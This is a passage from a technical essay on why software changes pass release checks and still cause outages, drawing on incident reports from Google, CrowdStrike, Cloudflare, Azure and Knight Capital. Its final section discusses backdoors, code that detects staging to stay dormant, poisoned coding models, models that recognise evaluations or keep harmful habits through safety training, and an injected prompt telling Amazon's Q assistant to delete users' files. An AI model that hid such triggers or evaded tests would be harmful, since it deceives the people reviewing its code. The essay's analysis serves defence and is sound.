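Google Cloud checks every API request, for example to see whether the customer has quota left. The central program for these checks, Service Control, runs separately in each region and reads its policies from a database there. Google copied policy changes to all regions almost instantly because quotas apply worldwide. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's full report on what went wrong.

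On 29 May, Google added a quota check to Service Control and released it region by region. The faulty code would run only after a certain kind of policy change, and none occurred during the rollout. The code had no error handling for missing values and no feature flag. Two weeks later, a policy with unintended blank fields entered the databases that Service Control reads. Service Control then tried to use a missing value and crashed repeatedly.

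| Time since the start | Event |
|---|---|
| Seconds | The policy reaches every region |
| 2 minutes | Engineers are investigating |
| 10 minutes | They know the cause |
| 25 minutes | A switch that turns off the faulty path is ready to roll out |
| 40 minutes | The switch has reached all regions, and the smaller ones begin to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posts its first public notice, late because the outage also hit its status page |
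| Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | The large region us-central1 recovers |

The large regions took longer because the restarting programs all queried the database at once and overloaded it. Programs can avoid this by waiting a random, increasing amount of time before each retry, but Service Control did not.

Testing a policy in staging with each field left blank in turn would have run the faulty path and crashed the program. Google puts more weight on the missing flag and says a flag would have let it catch the fault in staging. But the code also needed a policy to act on, so the result would have depended on when the policy was added. If Google had added it while the flag was on only in staging, only staging would have crashed. If the flag had already been on in every region, the outage would have happened anyway.

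Google had a related failure eight months later, when the Gemini API was disrupted for 1 hour and 58 minutes on 27 February. Google Cloud (2026) attributes the disruption to a configuration change in a safety filter that serves all Gemini models. The change opened code paths that failed on certain requests. Google promised to add mandatory validation checkpoints to its rollouts, so its June remedies had apparently not covered this service.

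### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike's security software runs a program called the sensor on customers' computers. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a crash stops the whole machine. CrowdStrike released new sensor code to its own staff first, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. To keep up with attackers, the company also sent out data files describing suspicious behaviour to look for, but it did not release these in stages.

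CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) and CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describe how one such file crashed its customers' machines.

1. On 28 February, a new sensor version introduced a template for rules about communication between programs. The template's definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. On 5 March, the template passed a stress test in staging, and CrowdStrike released the first rule based on it. Three more followed in April. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, which matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.
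3. On 19 July at 04:09 UTC, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in the 21st field. An automatic validator had approved them because it, too, expected 21 inputs.
4. When the next relevant event occurred on a computer, the sensor looked for the 21st value in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.
5. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes.

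TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* cites a Microsoft figure of about 8.5 million affected Windows devices. Withdrawing the file did not restart machines that had already crashed, and it took until 29 July for about 99 percent of Windows sensors to come back online.

CrowdStrike says it was confident in the July rules because of the March stress test, its trust in the validator and the success of earlier releases. But the earlier rules had never used the 21st field, so more releases like them would not have tested it. The validator compared each file with the same mistaken definition, so it was not an independent check. A test that an agent writes from its own misreading of a request has the same weakness.

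A test rule with a specific value in the 21st field would have run the faulty path. CrowdStrike had 12 automated test cases for the template, but an engineer had chosen their data by hand and put the wildcard in that field every time. The company now requires a test with a specific value in each field of every template, which means 21 tests for this one. It also compares the number of fields with the number of inputs whenever it builds the sensor. Engineers developed that check on the day of the outage, so the effort required can hardly be why the company didn't have it earlier.

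### Forgotten code and an oversized file

The trigger can also revive code that a company stopped using long ago. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, according to the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), a ruling by the US securities regulator. Knight had stopped using a function for splitting up customers' orders in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005, it moved the code that counted how much of an order had been filled, so the old function would no longer stop once an order was filled. Knight did not retest the function after the move.

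In late July 2012, Knight installed new code on eight servers in stages. It was meant to replace the old function, and it reused the flag that had once switched that function on. A technician missed one server. The trading programme that needed the flag did not begin until 1 August, so the staged installation could not reveal the fault. That morning, the missed server turned customers' orders into a continuous stream of trades. Engineers then removed the new code from the other seven servers, which made them run the old function too. Within about 45 minutes, 212 orders had produced 4 million trades.

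The SEC points out that a second person checking the installation could have noticed the missed server, and that a retest in 2005 could have found the fault. Before the market opened, Knight's systems also sent 97 automatic emails that named the old function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

At Cloudflare, which delivers and protects web traffic for other companies' sites, the trigger was an automatically generated data file. Cloudflare uses a model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. Every five minutes, a database query generated a new list of the traits, or features, that the model looks at. Cloudflare sent each list to its whole network at once because bots change their tactics quickly. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the query return duplicates (Cloudflare, 2025). The list normally held about 60 features,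 but the duplicates pushed it past the limit of 200 in the software that handles traffic. The newer version of that software didn't handle the error and crashed.

Cloudflare was making the permissions change gradually, one part of the database cluster after another. This did not limit the damage, because any updated part could generate a bad list for the entire network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose, because good and bad lists alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Engineers at first suspected an attack. Most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors.

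A sandbox test using a list of 201 features would have run the faulty code path. Staging could also have caught the problem, but only if it had run the query with the new permissions and then loaded the result into the traffic software.

### Releasing data as slowly as code

The most direct remedy is to release data and configuration in steps, as with code. CrowdStrike now sends new rules to a canary group and then to larger and larger groups, waiting after each step. Google has promised to copy data between regions gradually, even when the business wants it everywhere at once. In the shop, the marketing department could issue vouchers to 1 percent of customers first.

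The main drawback of staged releases is delay. A new rule against an attack protects nobody until it arrives, and a quota that changes region by region is temporarily inconsistent. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how often updates go wrong and how badly. Suppose one update in 2,000 would cause an outage costing 500 million euros, and a staged release would prevent nearly all of that loss. Staging would then be worthwhile if the delay cost less than about 250,000 euros per update. A security company could also use shorter steps for urgent rules, since a file that crashes machines immediately, like CrowdStrike's, would cause visible failures within minutes on a few hundred computers.

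Building the system takes work too. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) describes an effort that took more than two quarters and had priority over all the company's other work. Teams could already release configuration gradually, but doing so took each team considerable effort. A new tool, Snapstone, now packages a configuration change, releases it in steps, monitors the results and reverses the change if the results look bad. Cloudflare believes the whole programme would have prevented its November outage, but it does not report how many bad changes Snapstone has stopped.

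A staged release catches a latent bug only if the trigger occurs during one of the steps and the harm becomes visible before the next step begins. Knight's staged installation ended before the first order with the flag arrived. In an outage of Microsoft's Azure Front Door, the harm was not visible before the next step began. Some triggers, such as a date or an unusual customer order, never pass through a company's release system.

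### Flags that start switched off

A flag that is off by default lets a team install code everywhere without running it. The team can then switch the feature on for its own staff and gradually extend it to more users. GitLab, which makes a platform for software development, requires all new flags to start switched off. Google has said it will require such flags for every change to its critical programs.

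Switching on a flag tests the new code only if the data that code needs is also present. To test the discount rule, the shop would have to switch on the flag for a few employees and give them vouchers. Otherwise the canary would look healthy even though the faulty lines had not run.

Flags also multiply the number of versions of a program. Ten independent on/off flags allow 1,024 combinations, and no team tests them all. Teams also have to remove old flags eventually, or the code behind them stays in the program, as it did at Knight. Some changes are awkward to put behind a flag. Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, lists several kinds that don't need one, including automated restructuring of code and updates to outside libraries. Teams might well give these tasks to coding agents, so the exemptions could cover much of the agents' work.

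The off-switch is also code that may never have run. Cloudflare (2025) reports a second outage, on 5 December 2025, that began when engineers used one. They were gradually raising a size limit to protect customers from a newly discovered vulnerability. An internal testing tool could not handle the new limit, so they turned the tool off through a configuration system that reached every server within seconds. Cloudflare had used this off-switch before, but never on a rule that calls another set of rules. The older traffic software skipped the rule as intended, then looked for its result, which did not exist. The outage lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28 percent of Cloudflare's traffic.

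The fault behind Cloudflare's December 5 outage had been in the code for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) describes the outage as harm from a system meant to improve reliability. Cloudflare already knew that its global configuration system was dangerous, but had not finished the review it began after an outage in November. Teams can reduce the risk from latent faults like this one by testing each flag both on and off, and by trying the off-switch on a small part of production before they need it.

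### Malformed inputs and coverage reports

Fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of malformed inputs. A fuzzer might take a valid policy and blank a field, repeat a line or add too many entries. The test usually checks only that the program doesn't crash. That suits faults that cause crashes, such as those at Google and CrowdStrike and in Cloudflare's newer software, but not the double discount.

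Fuzzing can find simple triggers in few attempts. If a policy has 30 fields and the fuzzer blanks one at random each time, 90 attempts have about a 95 percent chance of including the dangerous field. If the trigger is one particular eight-digit number, the same chance would take about 300 million random attempts, and an adversary can choose a trigger like that.

The larger effort is in connecting the fuzzer to the right component with the right kind of input. The tests for Windows certification had already included fuzzing CrowdStrike's sensor, but they used the data files current at the time, and before July none of the files had required a value in the 21st field. Since the outage, the company has fuzzed this template and begun fuzzing other kinds of data file.

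A coverage report takes a different approach, by listing the new lines that have not yet run. Applied to a canary, the usual measure would be

diff coverage = new lines that ran / all new executable lines.

At Google, a production coverage report would have shown that the faulty path had not run in two weeks of production. The team could then have written a test for it, or at least treated those lines as unreleased when the policy change came. The report would probably not have helped CrowdStrike, because the function that failed on the 21st input presumably also read the other inputs, so its lines had already run many times. A list of the fields that had ever received a specific value would have been more useful. Coverage reports also cannot show missing error handling.

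Recording coverage slows a program down. If only the canary records it, the new version will look slower than the control group even when the code is fine. To avoid this, the team can record coverage in both groups or on a few extra machines excluded from the comparison. None of the companies above lists canary coverage among its remedies, and there seems to be no published evidence on how many outages it prevents.

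There is better evidence on tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) measured the share of agents' new code that projects' existing tests run. It was 61.5 percent in Java but only 27.0 percent in Python. In 64.8 percent of the Python pull requests, existing tests ran none of the changed lines. The gaps in coverage were largest in code that raises or handles errors.

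| Kind of new line | Not run by any test, Java | Not run by any test, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Condition ("if") | 13.3% | 62.5% |
| Assignment of a value | 16.1% | 63.1% |
| Call to another function | 36.7% | 73.6% |
| Raising an error | 67.5% | 82.3% |
| Inside an error-handling block | 86.0% | 81.0% |

The Java figure for error-handling blocks is based on only 43 lines, but the Python figure covers 1,356. Error-handling code often runs for the first time after something else has gone wrong, as with Cloudflare's kill switch.

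### Surviving bad input

Developers can also build a program to survive a trigger that every check missed. The simplest step is to test a value before using it. CrowdStrike added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list. Cloudflare's software now rejects a file it cannot read and keeps the last good one. If there is no usable old file, each service either continues without the feature ("fail open") or stops ("fail closed").

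Somebody has to decide whether a program should let requests through or block them when a check breaks, depending on which does less harm. Google wants Service Control to let requests through when a quota check breaks, so some customers may exceed their limits for a while. Doing the same when a password check breaks would let anyone in. A program that keeps running after a failure can also do damage that is harder to notice. In November, Cloudflare's older traffic software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers with rules against bots would have blocked many real visitors. A program that falls back on old data should therefore raise an alarm, or the team may not notice that the data are out of date.

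Code meant to handle bad data safely needs its own tests. CrowdStrike had designed its sensor to handle errors caused by bad data files, but it could not handle the error this file caused.

Cloudflare now also uses AI reviewers to enforce written coding rules across its codebase. One rule allows the programming shortcut behind the November crash only in tests and build scripts. Cloudflare says the rules would have stopped both outages at the merge request. That is plausible, since the company wrote the rules with these mistakes in mind, but it is little evidence that they would catch an unfamiliar mistake. Cloudflare has not published how many violations the reviewers find or how often the reviewers are wrong.

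### Can agents write the missing tests?

Many of the missing tests were simple, and an agent could write 21 variations of a rule in minutes. But on their own, agents often do not test the code they change. Dipongkor and colleagues found test changes in only 49.6 percent of the pull requests in which agents changed program code. Among merged requests with test changes, the agents' tests raised average coverage of the new lines from 70.5 to 86.1 percent in Java and from 24.8 to 34.5 percent in Python. Most of these requests showed no gain. In some Java projects the existing tests already covered everything, while in Python the agents often added tests that ran other code. The Java result comes from only 64 pull requests.

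Human developers may test their changes no better than agents do. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, 2026) compared 114,134 merged pull requests from 391 Java projects. Those with agent involvement had 1.50 to 1.58 times the odds of adding tests compared with those without. In the 95 projects where the comparison was possible, the study detected no difference in how much of the changed production code the tests covered.

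Agents seem to do better with a more specific task. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to identify ways a proposed change might go wrong. For each risk, the system builds a deliberately broken version of the program and writes a test that passes on the old code but fails on the broken version. It then runs these tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9 percent of changes, compared with 4.0 percent for a simpler method that did not consider what the change was meant to do.

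Most such failures were false alarms, so Meta used automatic assessors, which cut the amount of human review by about 70 percent. In roughly six weeks, the team asked 41 engineers, each about a suspicious result. Eight confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm. At five minutes each, the other 33 enquiries would have taken less than three hours in total, which is little time for preventing four serious failures. This estimate excludes the reviewers' time and the computing. The computing is expensive enough that Meta runs the system only on high-risk changes, overnight and on spare machines. Becker and colleagues do not report how many bugs the system missed.

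The method might have caught Google's fault, because a policy with blank fields would presumably have done no harm in the old version of Service Control but would have crashed the new one. It probably would not have caught CrowdStrike's, because the template was new and no test of it could have passed on the previous version. No published experiment appears to give agents the code from before such outages and measure how often they find the trigger. Until one does, the simplest use of an agent may be to give it the list of input fields and ask it to test each one with a normal value, a blank and a value that is too large.

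## Changes whose harm appears after the checks end

Test inputs that reach every new line are not enough to catch a change if its damage appears after the team stops watching. How much a longer soak time helps with these delayed-effect changes depends on whether the harm can occur at any moment or only after a set delay.

### What a longer soak time can catch

Suppose the shop's new version crashes a server whenever two requests arrive in an unlucky order. This may happen in the first minute or next month, and a server that has survived for a week is as likely to crash in the next hour as one that has just started. If servers run for τ hours on average before they crash, the chance of seeing at least one crash on m machines in w hours is

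P(at least one crash) = 1 − e^(−mw/τ).

With τ = 200 and ten machines, the chance is about 5 percent in one hour and about 70 percent in 24 hours. A 95 percent chance takes about 600 machine-hours, or 60 hours on ten machines and six hours on 100. In practice the shop would need longer, because a single crash is hard to distinguish from those that happen anyway. The Azure fault that Gandalf detected after more than 32 hours may have been of this kind, since it affected only a few machines at a time.

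Suppose that the new version uses a login key that expires 48 hours after installation, and that the code for renewing it is broken. Every server will fail when its key expires, but none will fail before then. The shop therefore has no chance of catching the fault by watching for one hour or even 24, whether it watches ten machines or 10,000.

A memory leak falls between these two cases. A server that loses 50 megabytes an hour and has 2 gigabytes to spare will fail after 40 hours, but a graph of its memory use shows the trend on the first day.

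| When the harm comes | Example | Do more machines help? | Does a longer soak help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| At any moment | A crash when two requests collide | Yes | Yes |
| A fixed time after installation | A key that expires after 48 hours | No | Only beyond 48 hours |
| On a calendar date | A calculation that fails on 29 February | No | Only if it includes the date |
| After a slow build-up | A memory leak | Hardly | Yes, and sooner if the team follows the trend |
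| At once, but out of sight | Damaged customer records | Only if something checks the records | Only if something checks the records |

A progressive rollout gives some protection when the harm appears a fixed time after installation, because the first machines to receive the change are also the first to fail. If the shop releases in ten daily steps, a fault that takes 48 hours to appear will show up after two or three of them. This only works if the rollout takes longer than the delay. If a calendar date triggers the fault, all the machines fail together, however gradually they received the change.

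### Azure Front Door, 9 October 2025

Azure Front Door, a Microsoft service with more than 210 locations, receives web traffic for other companies' sites and passes it on. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025), in *Azure Front Door*, explain that Microsoft released changes to it at three speeds. New program code took two to three weeks. Shared security data, such as lists of known attack patterns, had a soak time of more than 12 hours. Customers' own settings spread worldwide in five to ten minutes, as customers of such services expect. Both October outages began with customers' settings.

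The control plane translates these settings into metadata that the servers handling traffic can read. A protection system called ConfigShield then sends the metadata out in stages. At each stage, it checks that errors and response times stay within strict limits and rechecks the previous stage. After a successful rollout, it saves a "last known good" copy for automatic rollback.

In early October, Microsoft was moving some customers to a new version of the control plane. On 7 October, a particular sequence of customer operations made that version produce faulty metadata. ConfigShield stopped the metadata from spreading, and engineers switched the new version off, according to Microsoft's preliminary review, reproduced by Boltrics, a software company affected by the outage.

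To remove the faulty metadata, engineers began a manual cleanup on 9 October at 07:30 UTC that bypassed ConfigShield. The metadata reached later stages and triggered a latent bug that crashed servers. According to the timeline in *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), customers noticed problems from 07:50, and monitoring detected the loss of capacity at 08:13. Failure rates peaked at about 17 percent in Africa and 6 percent in Europe. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that 26 percent of the traffic-handling infrastructure in those regions was affected. The remaining sites took over the load and slowed down, and response times did not return to normal until 16:00.

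Here the check had worked, and a longer soak would not have helped because the cleanup skipped the check. Microsoft has since changed its tools and procedures so that cleanups must go through the same stages as any other change.

### Azure Front Door, 29 October 2025

Twenty days later, a different sequence of valid customer changes across two versions of the control plane produced another kind of incompatible metadata. Microsoft's tests had not covered every feature across different versions. These times come from Microsoft's full review, reproduced in Pingoru's *Rise Up incident* (2025).

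| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:35 | The customer change produces incompatible metadata |
| 15:36 | The metadata reaches a pre-production stage, which reports healthy |
| 15:39 | It has reached most locations worldwide |
| 15:41 | The first servers crash, starting in pre-production |
| 15:43 | ConfigShield blocks all further configuration changes |
| 15:45 | The crashes have spread to all locations |
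| 15:48 | Monitoring alerts engineers |
| 17:40 | Engineers begin sending out a repaired configuration |
| 18:30 | Some customers see improvement |
| 00:05 | Service is back to normal |

Every stage had reported healthy because of the order in which a server handled a new configuration.

1. The server's master process loaded the new configuration.
2. Its worker processes used the new configuration for new requests, while requests already in progress finished on the old one.
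3. The server reported success to the rollout system.
4. The master process later freed the memory that the old configuration had occupied.

The last step was asynchronous: it ran in the background, and nothing waited for it to finish. A latent bug in how the program counts the users of each piece of memory crashed the master process about five minutes after the configuration arrived, but ConfigShield waited only about one minute between stages. Its rechecks of earlier stages did not help, because the configuration had reached most of the world before the first server crashed. A six-minute wait in pre-production would probably have stopped the configuration there.

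The successful rollout had also replaced the "last known good" copy with the bad configuration, so engineers could not use it. They decided against older copies for the sake of stability and instead removed the problematic entries by hand. The repair began almost two hours after the first crash.

Restarting the servers took even longer. The full recovery sequence took about 4.5 hours, according to *Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the second post in Microsoft's series. A defect in the recovery process had made the servers discard their local copies of the translated settings, so they had to translate the settings of hundreds of thousands of customers again.

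In an early statement quoted in InfoQ's *Azure Front Door Outage*, Microsoft blamed a software defect that let deployments bypass the safety checks. According to the final review, however, the configuration went through the checks and passed. Closing a bypass would therefore have left the five-minute delay in place. Neither account attributes the faulty code to a coding agent.

### Did the repairs last?

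Microsoft blocked customers' configuration changes while it added safeguards, and lifted the block on 5 November. It made configuration processing synchronous, so a server now finishes processing a configuration before it reports success. Tiwari and colleagues expect this to expose any problem with incompatible metadata within ten seconds at each stage. Microsoft also added a stage before the canary and lengthened the soak times, which raised the time for a worldwide change from 5–10 minutes to about 45 minutes.

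Customers who need to change a route or block an attacker would not want the 45-minute wait to be permanent. Microsoft therefore built an isolated process, the Food Taster, to run on every server. It loads each new configuration before the master process does and receives no customer traffic. If it crashes, the server keeps running on the old configuration. Microsoft had planned to deploy it in January 2026, and by March it was running everywhere. By then, the time for a worldwide change had fallen to about 20 minutes.

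Tiwari and colleagues report that in a drill in January, engineers sent out a faulty configuration. The Food Taster crashed, the system stopped the update within about five seconds, and no customer traffic was affected. This is good evidence that the isolation works, although the engineers knew the configuration would cause a crash. A fault that appears only while a server is handling requests might get past the Food Taster, which handles none.

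The last post in the series on Microsoft's *azure front door* page says that all the repairs are complete and worldwide changes are back to their old speed. Undated help pages give longer maximum times for these changes, 20 minutes from Microsoft and 15 minutes in Azure China's *Azure Front Door frequently asked questions (FAQ)*. Those figures may be out of date or allow for slow cases.

Much of the extra soak time was thus temporary. Microsoft replaced it with checks that make configuration faults appear sooner, which is better where possible. A fault that appears only after ten minutes of live traffic could still go unnoticed until after a rollout of five to ten minutes. Another change should limit the damage in that case. Each server process now loads a customer's settings only when it receives traffic for that customer, and Microsoft spreads customers over different groups of processes.

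### Grace periods, dates and expired holds

Other delays are too long for any reasonable soak. Google's authentication system failed for about 47 minutes on 14 December 2020, which locked people out of Gmail, YouTube and other services that require a login. Google's incident report traces the failure to a change in October, when engineers registered the account service with a new quota system. Parts of the old system remained and wrongly reported the service's usage as zero. A grace period delayed enforcement, but when it ended, the quota system automatically cut the service's allowance, and the account database could no longer accept updates.

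Monitoring the error rate for even a month would have shown nothing wrong, but the false usage report was present long before the outage. A check for busy services reporting zero usage could have caught the fault before it affected any user. Google had safety checks against unintended quota changes, but they did not cover zero usage reported for a single service.

A leap-day bug caused the Azure outage of 29 February 2012. When a virtual machine started, a program created a security certificate valid for one year. It calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year, which gave 29 February 2013, a date that does not exist, so the program stopped. After three failed attempts, which took 75 minutes, Azure treated the server's hardware as broken and moved its virtual machines to other servers, where some of them failed too and spread the problem. The same code would have passed a soak of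 any length in 2011.

The release process can also delay the harm. Microsoft's *Azure status history* describes an outage on 30 September 2026 that affected network services in 33 regions. Microsoft had paused operating-system updates for a group of gateways, the machines that connect customers' networks to Azure. When the pause expired, many updates resumed within a short time, and the restarting gateways all requested their configuration. An earlier change had made each request slower to process. The extra requests and slower processing overwhelmed the regional control planes.

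Some gateways also reported themselves healthy before they had recovered their routes. The update then moved on to the backup gateway, and for a while neither gateway worked. As with Front Door a year earlier, the health signal came too soon. Microsoft planned to resume paused updates in stages from October 2026 but did not expect to finish the stricter gateway health checks until March 2027.

A delay also makes the cause harder to find. The day before, a deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region had cleared a service's caches at peak time. Customers of Azure's AI services noticed failures 25 minutes later. Engineers did not connect the extra traffic to the deployment until almost seven hours after it began, when the service had already recovered.

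### Damage that stays in the data

A rollback restores the old code but not the data that the new code has damaged. Suppose a coding agent rewrites the program that updates an online shop's customer records, and the new version cuts every address off after 40 characters. No page fails, but parcels start coming back about a week later, and somebody finds the cause ten days after the change. If the program updates 5,000 records a day and 2 percent have long addresses, the new version has damaged 1,000 addresses by then.

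Restoring the whole database from a backup would bring back the addresses but delete the orders placed since. The shop can instead copy just the addresses, if it still has a backup from before the release. If it keeps backups for seven days, the oldest one contains the damage from the first three days, and about 300 addresses are lost. The shop therefore has to keep backups for longer than it takes to notice a fault.

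Google had a larger case in 2012, when a user of its music service reported that some tracks no longer played. A program meant to delete data that Google no longer needed had also removed about 600,000 references to audio files, affecting 21,000 users. About 161,000 of the tracks had disappeared before they could be backed up to tape, according to Google's engineers.

Integrity checks look for such damage directly. The shop could compare each address before and after an update, or check every night that the items in each order add up to its total. Checking a random sample is often enough. By the 3/n rule used for canary requests, a sample of about 150 records has a 95 percent chance of including a damaged one if 2 percent are damaged. If 0.1 percent are damaged, the shop needs about 3,000 records.

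The sample has to come from records that the new version has changed, because a sample of a large database would otherwise include few, if any, of the canary's records. If an agent writes the check, it may build its own 40-character limit into it, so comparing old and new values is safer when a change should not alter the data.

### Bringing the harm forward

For a fixed delay, shortening the delay is usually more practical than waiting for it to end. If the code takes the current time as an input, a test can supply any date. A test of the Azure certificate program with 29 February as the date would have failed within seconds. Other useful dates to test include the end of the year, the days when clocks change and the expiry date of every certificate or trial period. If the delay is a setting, a test can reduce a grace period from two months to one minute. A tester could have shortened the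 idle hour in Claude Code in the same way.

Moving the clock of a whole staging system is harder because outside services may reject requests that carry the wrong time, and valid certificates can appear expired. The team also has to know which delays exist. A coding agent could search a program for dates, timeouts and expiry periods and write a test for each, but it may overlook a period that another team's system enforces, as in Google's outage.

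Accelerated load helps when the harm depends on the number of requests rather than elapsed time. If a program leaks 20 kilobytes per request, 2 gigabytes of spare memory last for 100,000 requests. The shop's canary, which receives 5 requests a second, would use up that memory in about five and a half hours, while a test that sends 100 requests a second would do so in about 17 minutes. The faster test would not make a 48-hour key expire any sooner.

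### How long should a security fix wait?

A longer soak delays good changes as well as bad ones. For faults that can strike at any moment, a team can estimate when waiting stops being worthwhile. Let q be the chance that a release contains such a fault, L the loss if the fault gets through and c the cost of each hour of delay. The expected total cost is

qL × e^(−mw/τ) + cw,

and it is lowest at

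w = (τ/m) × ln(qLm / (cτ)),

or at zero if this is negative. Take a 1 percent chance of a fault that would cost a million euros, again with τ = 200 and ten machines. If an hour's delay costs 50 euros, the best soak time is about 46 hours. If the release closes a security hole and each hour costs 500 euros, the best soak time is zero. With 100 machines it would be 4.6 hours, so a larger canary can make some soak worthwhile even for an urgent fix, although it exposes more customers to a bad one.

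The numbers are invented, and a team will rarely know τ for a fault it has not yet found. The formula still shows why using one soak time for every change is a poor rule. It does not cover faults that appear after a fixed delay, which any soak shorter than that delay will miss.

One compromise is to have a new firewall rule record matching requests before it blocks any. In October 2026, Microsoft published firewall rules for customers who could not immediately update the programming language PHP, which had two critical flaws. For a rule against a particular upload feature, it suggested blocking matching requests. For rules against form fields nested 20 or more levels deep, it recommended only recording matches at first, because legitimate sites might also use such fields. Customers could then see whom a rule would have blocked, but the rule would stop no attacks in the meantime.

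Skipping the soak altogether can make an emergency worse. During the leap-day outage, Microsoft rushed a repair to seven clusters that were in the middle of another update. The repair combined incompatible components and disconnected virtual machines that had been running normally. A short trial on one of those clusters would probably have revealed the problem, because the machines lost their connections as soon as the repair arrived.

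## Deliberately hidden changes

Azure's certificate program failed on 29 February because nobody had thought of that date. Someone who wants a program to do harm can choose a date that testers are unlikely to try. A common deliberate change is the backdoor, hidden code that gives access or extra rights to anyone who knows its trigger. The shop could run a backdoored version for years without a failed order, and the usual canary metrics would probably miss a break-in too.

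### Triggers that testers never send

More tests and traffic help expose accidental faults, but a deliberate fault can be set to trigger on an input that no customer would send.

Suppose that hidden code in the shop runs only when a number in the order has one particular value. If the number is b bits long, it has 2^b possible values. The chance that N random inputs include the right one is

P(trigger found) = 1 − (1 − 2^−b)^N ≈ 1 − e^(−N/2^b).

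| Length of the trigger | Possible values | Chance of hitting it with a billion random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 65,536 | Practically certain |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 21% |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | About 1 in 18 billion |

A computer running a million tests a second would need about 585,000 years to try every 64-bit value. Sixty-four bits is eight characters of text, so random testing has no realistic chance of finding even a short password.

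Fuzzers often beat these odds because many of them keep any input that reaches new code and then vary it. If a program compares an eight-character password one character at a time, and the fuzzer can detect each successful comparison, the fuzzer needs at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses. A cryptographic check removes this advantage because a nearly correct guess reaches no more code than a completely wrong one.

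Hidden code can also check where it is running. The shop's staging system has test card numbers, a light load and perhaps the word "staging" in its address, and the code could stay inactive if it detects any of these. Making staging more like production removes some of these signs, but a single remaining one is enough to identify the environment. Code review avoids this weakness because a reviewer can question a strange condition without knowing which value satisfies it.

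### Who might hide a change

An outsider, a poisoned model or a model with aims of its own could hide a change in the shop's code, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these possibilities than for others.

*Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) lists several cases in which outsiders put backdoors in software. In 2010 and 2011, attackers took over the distribution servers of two file-transfer programs, ProFTPD and vsFTPd, and offered backdoored releases for days. In 2021, other attackers broke into the server that held PHP's source code, but the project found their backdoor before an official release. A coding agent that installs a backdoored library brings the backdoor into the project it is working on, just as a human programmer would.

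An outsider can also try to take over the agent by placing instructions in something it reads, such as a bug report. In July 2025, somebody inserted a prompt telling Amazon's Q coding assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources, and the prompt shipped in a public release. The attempt did no damage because, according to Amazon's security bulletin, a syntax error kept the code from running.

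Coding models learn from large amounts of public text and code, so an attacker who publishes some of it might teach a model to write insecure code in certain situations. Researchers have shown in experiments, often on small models, that this kind of poisoning works. The experiments do not show that anyone has poisoned a commercial coding agent.

The evidence for sabotage is weakest where a model would be pursuing its own aims. People, not AI systems, planted the backdoors described below. Experiments show that a model can keep a harmful habit through safety training, but researchers had given the model that habit. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026), the model shows more signs of recognising evaluations, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

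Some culprits know more about the team's tests than others. An agent working on the shop's code can read its tests and staging scripts, so an agent with harmful aims, or one under an outsider's control, could know which inputs they leave out. Someone who poisoned a model's training data a year earlier knows nothing about the shop and has to rely on a flaw that works in many programs. Such general flaws should be easier to detect with a scanner.

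### What exposed earlier cases

In November 2003, someone added two lines to a copy of the Linux source code. The developers kept the master copy in a system called BitKeeper, where each change needed approval. The attacker altered only a second copy, kept in an older system called CVS. The lines looked like a check for invalid options, but they contained one equals sign where a comparison needs two, so they gave administrator rights to any program that made a certain unusual request. Ordinary tests would have passed, because the lines had no effect unless a program made that request.

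The change stood out because it had no link to an approved change in BitKeeper, as InfoQ's *Linux Backdoor* (2013) explains. Developers then read the lines, and one of them suspected a backdoor. In *Re: BK2CVS problem*, McVoy (2003) admitted missing the single equals sign until someone else pointed it out, so even a reader with reason to be suspicious could overlook it. The altered code never went into a release, according to Debian's *CVE-2003-1161*. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) calls the change definitely deliberate, but nobody knows who made it.

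The Underhanded C Contest invites programmers to write a program that would pass a code review, secretly does harm and can pass for a mistake if anyone finds out (Åkesson, *Faking Fissile Material*). The 2015 task was to subvert a nuclear disarmament treaty with a program that checks for fissile material. Åkesson won, according to Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*. Craver (2016), in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*, reports more than 40 entries, all of high quality.

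The contest shows that skilled programmers can hide harmful behaviour in a program that does a simple job. Its results don't measure how often reviewers miss such code, because the judges knew every entry contained hidden behaviour.

#### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private Sector Response* attributes the attack on Orion to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The attackers got into the company's network in September 2019, did a trial run with test code, and began adding hidden code in February 2020.

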